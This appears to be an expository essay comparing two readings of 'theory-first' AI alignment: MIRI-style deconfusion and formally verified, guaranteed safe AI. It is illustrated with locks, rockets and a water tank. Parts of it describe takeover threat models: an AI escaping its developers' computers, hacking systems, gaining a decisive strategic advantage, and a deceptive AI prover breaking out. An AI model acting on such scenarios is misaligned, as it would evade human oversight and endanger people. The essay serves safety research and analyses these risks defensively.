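# Deconfusion and formal proof: two meanings of theory-first AI alignment

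## Why a single chance is said to require theory, and what "theory" can mean

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Alignment researchers worry mostly about agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose actions in response. A chess program is a simple agent, and software that can run a company's servers is a more capable one. An agent's goal is the outcome its choices tend to bring about across many circumstances, which may differ from the outcome its designers wrote down. An AI is aligned when the people who build and use it would endorse its goals and its ways of pursuing them. Researchers dispute all of these definitions, and some think the lack of better ones is the main danger.

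Theory-first alignment is the view that the theory needed to make a powerful AI safe must exist before anyone deploys that AI. The usual argument is that humanity may get only one chance to get this right, so the theory has to come first. But "theory" can mean either conceptual clarity about agents and goals or a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a particular system is safe. People can therefore accept the whole argument and still disagree about which kind of theory it requires.

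### The first critical try

The best-known statement of the one-chance claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment non-profit. In a June 2022 essay often called the *List of Lethalities*, he wrote that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at running a dangerously intelligent AI, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. More generally, the first critical try is the first time an AI runs in conditions where it could cause irreversible catastrophe.

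Yudkowsky's examples of such an AI include one that could gain unauthorised access to the internet and pay somebody to assemble dangerous molecular machinery, and another that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Steven Adler describes a simpler mechanism in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In Adler's account, the AI leaves its developers' computers and spreads across the internet like a virus, after which nobody can unplug it.

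*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) opens with NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Engineers could not reach the lander, but they could send it new software by radio. An update meant for the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. A commenter on the paper objected that more diligence on Earth could have prevented this particular mistake. That seems right. Viking illustrates how a repairable system becomes unrepairable, but it is little evidence of whether the engineers lacked a theory.

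Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, makes the idea more precise by tying it to the point at which AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until then, people can rely partly on what the AI is unable to do, but afterwards their survival depends on how it makes choices. The advantage might belong to a single AI, to a group of AIs that can coordinate, or to many AIs that each grab power separately over a short or long period. Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent any single AI from ever having it, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. It looks harder to keep a coordinated group from gaining the advantage, since the best defence against one very capable AI may be other very capable AIs. He adds that the first critical try may happen without anyone knowing it.

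### From one try to theory

Mechanize, an AI start-up whose critique *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises". Numbered, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could fail in a way that nobody can undo.
2. Trial and error makes a design reliable only when people survive the errors and can learn from them.
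3. So confidence in the first critical try must come from something other than trial and error.
4. Theory, an understanding of why a system behaves as it does that extends to conditions nobody has tested, is the candidate.
5. So the theory must come before the deployment.

Premise 2 is close to arithmetic. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that failed on average exactly once per million miles would still have about a 37% chance (1/*e*) of driving a million miles without failing. A tester who wants 95% confidence can claim only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Establishing any such bound requires a great many miles on which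 a failure would be tolerable. The bound also no longer applies when conditions change, for instance if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars.

The step to 3 is shakier because, as Yudkowsky grants in the 2022 essay, people can run trials on weaker AIs that could not kill anyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but says people can learn from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was always asking whether people can learn *enough*, and that nobody thinks they learn nothing. Carlsmith separates the same points using the example of a sip from a bottle of water. The sip is a critical try with respect to poison, and the drinker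 would not get to learn from it, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. Humans have also got complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough.

So the argument also assumes that experience with weaker AIs will not, on its own, teach people enough about the dangerous one. The main reason to believe this is that an AI's situation changes when it becomes able to win. MIRI's online resources for the Yudkowsky and Soares book compare the problem to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country after a trial period as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well in the town because the townspeople can still throw him out. An observer would need some theory of Bob to infer from that behaviour how he would treat a parliament once he had an army behind him. The analogy is fair,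 but it does not show how much of what the observer learns in the town would apply to the country, and a long sequence of gradually more powerful Bobs would reveal more than one mock dictatorship. Many alignment researchers reject the assumption that experience with weaker AIs is not enough, or the whole idea of a single decisive try, and think that empirical work on successive systems will be enough.

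Evidence could in principle settle the disagreement, but it might come too late. When someone called the difficulty of the various alignment problems an empirical question, Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test the difference between them "before the mission-critical stage".

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise that illustrates what theory is supposed to contribute in premise 4. A metal ball will roll down a toy-car ramp and off the edge, and participants must decide where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure anything and make partial runs, stopping the ball at the bottom of the ramp, but they get only one full run. Someone who knows some mechanics can use the partial runs to predict the full one, by measuring the ball's speed *v* at the end of the ramp and the height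 *h* of the drop. If the ramp ends level and air resistance is negligible, the ball falls for a time √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands at a horizontal distance *v*√(2*h*/*g*). At 2 metres per second from a height of 0.8 metres, the cup should go about 81 centimetres out.

Mechanics, however, came out of centuries of repeatable experiments. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The engineers who developed that understanding had many collapsed bridges to study. These cases are good evidence that theory can replace retries of a particular job, but much weaker evidence that people can develop the theory without failures to learn from. Alignment researchers would have to do that if premise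 1 and the further premise are both true.

A theory can also be mostly right and still give a badly wrong prediction. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. Their physics was sound in most respects, but they had treated lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, as practically inert, and it reacted in the explosion.

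The five steps don't imply that the theory will arrive in time. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky treats the deadline as a separate difficulty, created by the growing number of organisations able to build such an AI. He thinks a single try would be frightening even with unlimited time.

### Four products, one lock

Premise 4 doesn't specify what the theory must consist of. "Theory" can refer to at least four different things, and the example of an electronic keypad lock on a front door is enough to show how they differ.

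The owner wants a lock that lets only the right people in. She realises that no keypad can recognise the right people. It can only recognise a string of digits, which is known to the people she told and anyone who watched them enter it. She therefore has two problems, how the lock responds to digits and who learns them. This distinction is a *clear concept*. She has calculated nothing, but she will no longer waste money on a better keypad when the trouble is that a lodger tells people the code.

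Next she writes down what the lock must do. The bolt must withdraw only after somebody enters the stored four-digit code, and after five wrong entries in a row the keypad must ignore all input until she resets it with a key. These requirements become a *formal definition* of a secure lock when she writes them in mathematical notation as a condition on every possible sequence of button presses. The definition can serve as a specification, a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. It doesn't prove that any lock meets it, since she could write the same definition for a lock that violates it.

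A *theorem about an idealised model* goes further. Suppose a lock meets the definition, its code is chosen at random from the 10,000 possibilities, and a burglar learns nothing from a wrong entry except that it was wrong. Five different guesses then succeed with probability 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The result is certain, given the assumptions. On a real door, four of the keys may be visibly worn. If the code uses each of them once, only 24 orderings remain, and five guesses succeed about 21% of the time. The theorem is still true, but its assumptions don't hold for that door.

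Finally, the manufacturer might supply a *machine-checked proof about the built system*. Starting from the program inside the lock and a description of its processor, the manufacturer derives that no sequence of button presses can violate the specification, and writes the derivation so that a small checking program can verify every step. Testing could never establish this, because there is no limit to the number of sequences. The proof rests on a world model, a description of how actions affect the surroundings, which here assumes that the processor works as its manual describes and that only the motor moves the bolt. The proof can therefore be valid even if a burglar can move the bolt with a strong magnet or climb through an open kitchen window. It also would not reveal that the owner forgot to require that people inside can get out during a fire.

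### Which of these "theory first" demands

The argument can be read as a call for deconfusion, Soares's 2018 term for research that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. On this reading, the main goal is a clear concept, and formal definitions and theorems are welcome as signs that the concept is coherent. MIRI (2018) stated that solving its research problems was not meant to yield direct instructions for building an aligned AI.

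Someone who takes the demand for theory as a call for proof wants the machine-checked proof about the built system, and also needs the formal definition, because a proof requires a specification. Guaranteed safe AI, the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, belongs on this side, though it also allows quantitative guarantees weaker than a full proof. The theorem about an idealised model is somewhat useful to both camps but not enough for either. Much of MIRI's published mathematics takes this form, which may be why outsiders have so often thought MIRI was trying to prove AI safe.

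People do confuse the two meanings. In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky says that he is not asking for "provable" alignment, and that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes him as writing that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. Another participant in the same thread admitted to having conflated pessimists about alignment with the people who work on provably safe AI. The confusion comes partly from MIRI's own circle. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said that for a safety-critical system "you want to get certain kinds of guarantees" about its behaviour, which sounds a lot like a request for proof.

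Success is much easier to judge for a proof than for a concept, because a program can check a derivation, but there is no agreed test for whether researchers have stopped being confused. Another question is whether either kind of theory would be enough alone, since there would be no second try to expose a badly chosen specification or a clear idea that nobody managed to build. An argument for putting theory first is also hard to assess without knowing which kind of theory its author had in mind, so it matters who has held which reading, and when.

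## Deconfusion: thinking clearly about agency and goals

Soares introduced the word "deconfusion" in a 2018 essay about MIRI's research plans. It means making people able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. The essay quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who says that most of the institute's efforts would seem inane to her without this concept. MIRI had spent years on the basic theory of reasoning and decision-making, and had done very little engineering, while warning that human survival was at stake. That focus on theory made sense only if what people mainly lacked was clear concepts.

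### Infinity, electromagnetism and the real world

Soares's simplest example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor resolved the confusion by defining two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. Suppose we add eight new items to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, and pair each old number *n* with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so 8 plus infinity is still infinity.

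The nonsense came from the subtraction. Removing infinitely many numbers from the list can leave none, or eight, or infinitely many, depending on which ones we remove. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so we can't cancel infinity from both sides of an equation. Soares understood this at twenty because other people had worked out the concepts and passed them on, not because he was a better mathematician than the experts of 1700.

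He also uses the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. In Soares's telling, James Clerk Maxwell read the notes and expressed their content in three lines. Maxwell's 1865 paper actually had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside worked out in the 1880s the compact form that students now learn. This history arguably supports Soares, who expects people to express an understanding more briefly as they work on it.

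Neither example quite matches AI. Like the bridge engineers, Faraday could be wrong without disaster, and he had spent decades working with coils and magnets. Cantor needed no experiments, but he also was not studying a physical object. MIRI's 2018 programme included writing software to test its researchers' intuitions, but that software could only stand in for the dangerous system.

Soares's third example is a confusion that he had not resolved. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reasoned about positions on a board. Intuitively, nobody needs to worry about either one taking over the world, even with implausible amounts of computing power. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is unclear what that phrase means. Requiring the possibilities the system considers to include an exact description of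 the universe would rule out ancient humans, who reasoned well about their surroundings without suspecting that equations describe them. Requiring the system to build small internal representations of the whole of reality leaves unexplained why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused. Without a definition, a developer would have no clear way to tell whether a new system was reasoning about the real world in the sense that matters for alignment.

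### The missing orbit

Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, takes place in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have neither calculus nor Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks pilots can aim a spaceplane at where the Moon will be, and steer if they drift off course. Beth, a mathematician, studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth indefinitely, and Alfonso can't see what this has to do with the Moon.

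Beth lacks the concept of an orbit. A ball fired horizontally falls a distance *gt*²/2 in a short time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Meanwhile the Earth's surface curves away beneath it by about (*vt*)²/(2*R*), where *v* is the ball's speed and *R* is the Earth's radius. The two distances are equal when *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, and at that speed the ball keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. The calculation ignores the air, the Moon and everything about rockets, so nobody could plan a mission with it. But someone who has done the calculation knows that an object can fall forever without landing, and will no longer think that getting to the Moon is mostly about aiming in the right direction.

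Alfonso assumes that Beth wants a mathematical guarantee. She says she doesn't, and that no theorem would make her feel certain where a real rocket will end up. But if she could prove that a rocket launched in a perfect vacuum would reach the Moon, engineers might be able to get a real one there by adding steering jets. She thinks the chance of success is currently about 0%, and she wants to raise it above that, not from 99% to 100%. She asks Alfonso for a sketch of how a simplified version of his rocket would move, definite enough that he can't say "Oh, I didn't mean that" whenever someone finds a flaw.

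The dialogue explains well what MIRI was trying to do. It is weaker as an argument that MIRI was right, because its readers already know that Newton's laws exist and that Alfonso's plan fails. People dispute whether AI is missing a theory of this kind, and whether training AI systems and correcting their mistakes resembles Alfonso's steering. Beth's worry that steering fins may stop working at high altitude represents the worry that lessons from weak AIs won't apply to strong ones, but the analogy gives no independent reason to believe the claim about AI. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* also says little about the work that would remain once the orbit was understood. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, and that engineers had many other problems to solve.

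### Three tests of success

Soares writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and by his own account MIRI could not yet do this in 2018. He admitted that if pressed on what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming", he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense. Bensinger (2018) shared the essay on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and a commenter called John_Maxwell suggested one source of the trouble. MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to change its surroundings to suit its preferences. These may have little in common, since a program can minimise a function without having any preferences.

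It is harder to tell when researchers have passed, because a precise definition can capture the wrong thing. Cantor's definition of size implies that there are as many even numbers as counting numbers. A mathematician could instead measure the fraction of the first *n* counting numbers that are even, which approaches one half as *n* grows. Both definitions are precise, and which one deserves to be called "size" depends on what it is for.

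Another test is whether the understanding transfers to other people. Soares says that in 1998 even serious thinkers made remarks about AI risk that now sound confused, such as "we could just unplug it", whereas by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid such confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He adds that machine-learning scientists began to take the risk seriously only after its proponents had clarified their concepts. That may be true, but machine learning also became much more powerful over the same period, and that would have got scientists' attention anyway.

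Outsiders could check for transfer by teaching the concepts to people who had not helped develop them and seeing whether those people reached the same conclusions about new cases. The early evidence is discouraging. In a 2018 essay, Soares wrote that he kept meeting "deep misunderstandings" among people who had read MIRI's papers, and that even the idea of deconfusion was hard to get across. The essay also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly for fear that they would help people build more capable AI, so outsiders could not run the check on those results. Passing the check would also be only weak evidence that the concepts are right, because mistaken methods such as astrology can be taught too.

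The third test is more substantive. In 2015 MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance if computing power were unlimited. Soares illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could not play the game, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly. The program lists every legal move and every reply until it reaches the end of every possible game, then works backwards. If *V*(*s*) is the value of position *s* to the player whose turn it is, then *V*(*s*) is the largest value of −*V*(*s*′) among the positions *s*′ that the player can move to. No real computer could finish the calculation. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, didn't search every game to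 its end, but it used the same concepts of a game tree and a search through it.

Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Researchers do know a brute-force method for a related problem, in which a box gives the computer a score to maximise. The computer treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works, discards those that contradict its observations, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the actions it predicts will score best. This is roughly AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. But the box has to be indestructible, since otherwise the best plan may be to break it open and set the score to its maximum.

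With diamond there is no score to read, so the computer has to find the carbon atoms inside its hypotheses, which are arbitrary programs with no labelled parts. It also has to keep finding the carbon after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write a program that could do this, even for a computer of that size.

Failure is easier to see on this test than on the others, because anyone who claims to understand the problem has to write a program. It is harder to tell whether a program passes, since nobody can run it and its author would still have to argue that it makes diamond rather than something else.

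Critics questioned whether this was the right test. Replying to *MIRI's Approach*, which Soares posted as So8res (2015), Kaj Sotala argued that assuming unlimited computing power could direct researchers towards the wrong problems. A computer with no limits can keep a single model of the universe in terms of its smallest parts, but a real system has to switch between rough and detailed models and keep "carbon" meaning the same thing in all of them. Sotala expected AI researchers to solve that problem in their normal work, since any generally intelligent system would need a solution. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, in which engineers combine many special-case approximations and judge them by experiment.

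Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s, could have said the same about their own complicated rules, until Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic models that did the job better. He also imagined asking a future programmer how her AI built its model of the world. He strongly expected her to walk him through the algorithm, and wondered whether jacob_cannell thought she would instead say it was just a big neural net she had trained for a long time. In reply, jacob_cannell said that Pearl's models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing most of the rest.

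Engineers at today's leading AI companies would have to give something close to the neural-net answer. So the test was a poor guide to what people must understand to build capable AI, though it could still be a good guide to what they must understand to control it. By 2018 Soares was making this distinction explicitly. He wrote that people could reach powerful AI by trial and error without coherent concepts, much as evolution produced human brains. But evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control, and he feared that AI developers would get a similarly unexpected result.

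In the same essay, Soares conceded that the deconfusion in MIRI's results had to be "discerned mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the understanding let anyone do. He thought this was partly because a resolved confusion usually sounds obvious once stated. He also apologised for poorly explaining, in his own papers, what had confused him. Despite his candour, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a group that was slowly becoming less confused from one that was building a private vocabulary.

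### Four arguments for the research

It is also unclear what the research is supposed to deliver. Much of the disagreement concerns "highly reliable agent designs", a research programme that Soares and Fallenstein set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covers how an agent should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about logical facts and reason about agents more capable than itself. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that people had given four different reasons for pursuing the programme, and that researchers often mixed them up.

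A company that has trained a large neural network may want to know whether it can safely deploy it. On the *incidental utility* argument, the research would give the company useful things to look out for, such as ways a flawed decision procedure could cause trouble. On the *deconfusion* argument, it would help the company's engineers understand what they mean when they ask whether the network is safe, and so notice and fix problems, though they might get no precise theory. On the *precise specification* argument, the research would produce a theory of agency exact enough to build an AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons, but this AI might have nothing in common with the company's network. On the *prediction* argument, the company could apply the theory to its existing network and learn roughly what the network will do.

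Rice and Manheim express the difference between precise specification and prediction in logical terms. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true for at least one advanced system, while prediction requires one that makes it true for all of them. Taken literally, prediction is impossible, since Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who does aim for prediction, means something looser. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to quantum mechanics but in practice lets physicists predict things they could never calculate from the behaviour of individual particles. *P*(*x*) concerns understanding rather than safety,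 so it could be true of a network that its developers correctly predict will seize power.

All the arguments except incidental utility include the claim that alignment is hopeless without this kind of work. That makes incidental utility easier to defend, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund this research rather than something else. Rice and Manheim found that MIRI's staff mostly gave the deconfusion argument. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, also said that he expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up eventually. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had made the prediction argument, although some critics seemed to be attacking it.

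### Would it apply to real systems?

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident in it, but he doubted that this research would supply one. He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real system. AIXI, the obvious candidate, did not seem to have been applicable. He added, in a passage Rice and Manheim quote, that such descriptions might be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system". He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Given that alternative, he put the chance that MIRI's approach would be very helpful at around 10%.

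Soares replied that he expected the work to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. If people better understood how to reason about actions not taken, for example, they would have a better general understanding of the first powerful AIs and a better chance of dealing with deception or unstable goals. MIRI also never intended anyone to run its idealised algorithms. Soares had pointed out in 2015 that engineers benefit from probability theory without building perfect probabilistic reasoners. He also noted that DeepMind's founders had cited Shane Legg's thesis, which draws on the theory behind AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to start working on general AI. That is evidence that abstract theory can influence AI developers, though in this case it encouraged them to build general AI and did not make it safer.

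Dewey's objection is strongest against precise specification, which needs the theory to describe an AI that somebody will build. It doesn't rule out deconfusion, because a theory can improve how engineers think without describing their system. But probability theory also gives engineers usable results, such as bounds on the error of an estimate, and MIRI had nothing comparable to show Dewey. Much of his remaining hope was that advanced AI might look quite different from the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems are still large neural networks, so his doubts look better founded now than they did then.

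In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned whether there was a crisp theory to find. He thought many people around MIRI treated rationality and intelligence as if they resembled momentum, and he suspected they were more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can calculate with it exactly. Fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on countless details of an organism and its environment, and biologists have no simple formula for the fitness of a particular fox.

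Demski answered that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world" either. He worked on the subject because something about it still confused him, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe. This is a good answer if an imprecise theory would be enough, which Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted. He thought an imprecise theory can guide work on whatever it directly describes, but becomes unreliable when people try to build further layers on it. A theory of ideal agents would have to inform machine-learning research, which would have to inform the design of a particular AI, and too much could be lost along the way.

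The example of fitness suggests that Shah's objection is too strong as a general rule. Fitness is a messy concept, but Darwin's theory of natural selection used it to clear up a major confusion about how humans and other animals came to exist, and doctors use the theory to anticipate that bacteria will evolve resistance to a new antibiotic. But Darwin developed the theory by studying pigeons, barnacles and finches rather than by looking for axioms, which supports Ngo's other complaint. Ngo favoured deconfusion but doubted that mathematics and logic were the best way to achieve it, and thought that cognitive science or work on existing machine-learning systems might do better.

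## Machine-checked proof: what is proved, about what, and on which assumptions

Much of the appeal of formal proof is that people can check a proof without first agreeing on whether rationality is more like momentum or like fitness. Once a checking program has accepted a proof, people no longer need to argue about the reasoning, but they can still argue about whether the proof is about the right system and whether its assumptions hold in the real world.

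### Trusting the checker instead of the prover

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom (a statement people accept without proof) or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. Under one common rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". To check such a step, a program confirms that the longer of the two earlier lines consists of "if", a copy of the shorter one, "then", and a copy of the new line. The program only compares strings of symbols, so the check doesn't depend on what A and B mean.

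Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. Twenty symbols can form about 10<sup>65</sup> strings of length 50, and almost none are proofs. But *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that checking a candidate stays easy. Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python. The checker can verify any proof from the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all of mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length.

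This difference allows people to use a prover they don't trust. The prover might be a careless student, a buggy program, or a deceptive AI. It may fail to find a proof, but if the axioms are true, a correct checker won't accept a proof of a false statement. People also don't have to understand the proof, which could be millions of lines long.

An AI prover could still do harm in other ways, for instance by breaking out of the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world, and allowing it only to add facts to a library of theorems. This would probably help, but the prover would still learn a lot about computers from its training, which could help it break out.

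The trusted base is everything a proof relies on but does not prove. In pure mathematics, this means the axioms, the checker and the hardware that runs the checker. For a proof about a machine, such as the keypad lock, it also includes the specification and the world model.

### What a guarantee claims

In general, a safety guarantee is a claim that, relative to a world model *W*, a system *S* violates a specification *φ* with probability at most *ε*. Some parts of the world are too unpredictable to assign probabilities to, so *W* may allow a set of probability distributions. The bound must then hold for every distribution in the set. A traditional proof of safety is the case in which *ε* is zero.

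If *W* has a probability *δ* of being wrong, the real chance of a violation could be as high as *ε* + *δ*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this for systems that run for many steps. If *S* provably never violates *φ* within *W*, and *W* has at most a probability *δ* of failing at each step, then *S* will satisfy *φ* for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *δ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With one step a minute and *δ* equal to one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 59% after a year.

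Somebody has to estimate *δ* from experience of the world, because the proof doesn't supply it. The proof narrows down what the evidence has to be about, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence, which is what made the first critical try so worrying.

### A tank, and a leak

A water tank is a simple example. At each step the level *x* changes by *u* − *d*, where *u* is the amount a pump adds and *d* is the amount people draw off. The controller sets *u* to 5 when *x* is below 50, and to 0 otherwise. The specification is that *x* stays between 40 and 60. The world model is that *d* always lies between 0 and 5, and that the pump and the level sensor work perfectly.

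An engineer could simulate the tank for years without covering every possible sequence of demands. Instead, she can prove that if the level is between 45 and 55 now, it will still be between 45 and 55 after the next step. There are two cases:

- If *x* is at least 45 but below 50, the pump adds 5 and the new level is *x* + 5 − *d*. Since *d* is between 0 and 5, the new level is between *x* and *x* + 5, and therefore between 45 and 55.
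- If *x* is between 50 and 55, the pump adds nothing and the new level is *x* − *d*. This is between *x* − 5 and *x*, and therefore also between 45 and 55.

A tank that starts in this interval can never leave it, so it always satisfies the specification. The interval is a certificate, an easily checked object that shows that a system meets its specification. A sceptic can check it by redoing the arithmetic, without knowing how the engineer found it.

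Certificates are usually harder to find than this. In the tank, the whole permitted range from 40 to 60 would also have worked. But a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a wall, is about to hit it, so a proof that the car never hits the wall cannot use every state in which it has not yet done so. The proof has to identify a smaller set of positions and speeds from which the car can always stop in time.

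The world model allows people to use any amount of water from 0 to 5, in any order, without predicting how much they will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way more generally, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

Now suppose a pipe leaks and *d* rises to 7. From 50, with the pump off, the level falls to 43. The pump then adds 5 at each step while the tank loses 7, so the level falls to 41 and then 39, which violates the specification. The proof is still correct, but it only covers cases where *d* is at most 5. A sensor stuck at 49 could instead make the level too high, because the pump would never switch off. With no demand, the level would rise from 50 to 55, 60 and 65.

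The engineer could change the world model to allow *d* to be as high as 7. She then couldn't prove that the tank is safe, because a pump that adds 5 can't keep up with a steady loss of 7. This failure is useful because it shows that she needs a bigger pump. With one that adds 7, the same argument shows that a level between 43 and 57 will stay in that range. But every such change costs money, and no pump would be enough if the world model allowed leaks of any size.

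She could also monitor whether the world model is still true. She knows *u* and can read the level before and after each step, so she can calculate *d*. If the level drops from 50 to 43 with the pump off, *d* must be 7, and she learns this before the level leaves the permitted range. She can then start a backup pump. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems this way and having a trustworthy backup ready, because just switching a system off may be dangerous, as it would be for the controller of a moving car.

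Monitoring works here because the leak is slow. If the tank burst and lost 20 units in one step, the level would be 30 before the engineer knew anything was wrong. On a first critical try, monitoring would help only if people could see that the world model had failed and still had time to act before the damage became irreversible.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its grades

The guaranteed safe AI framework applies the same scheme to AI systems. It consists of a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, also led a programme on the idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

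The framework includes a world model because most of what people care about happens outside the AI. Suppose an AI recommends doses of a drug. Without a world model, a verifier could show that the AI never recommends more than 10 milligrams, but it would need a model of the patient's body to show that the AI never recommends a dose that kills a patient. By the paper's definition, the world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should err towards treating too many outcomes as possible, as the engineer's model did when she allowed for the leak. The specification should reflect how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

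Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
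| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts that humans have audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
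| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

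They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people who trust the checker don't have to read the proof.

The tank's verifier would get the top grade, since anybody can follow the argument, and its specification would be at level 3. The paper puts world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5 in principle. That seems generous, since a leak was enough to make the tank's model false. The example also shows that a top grade for the verifier can't make up for a poor world model.

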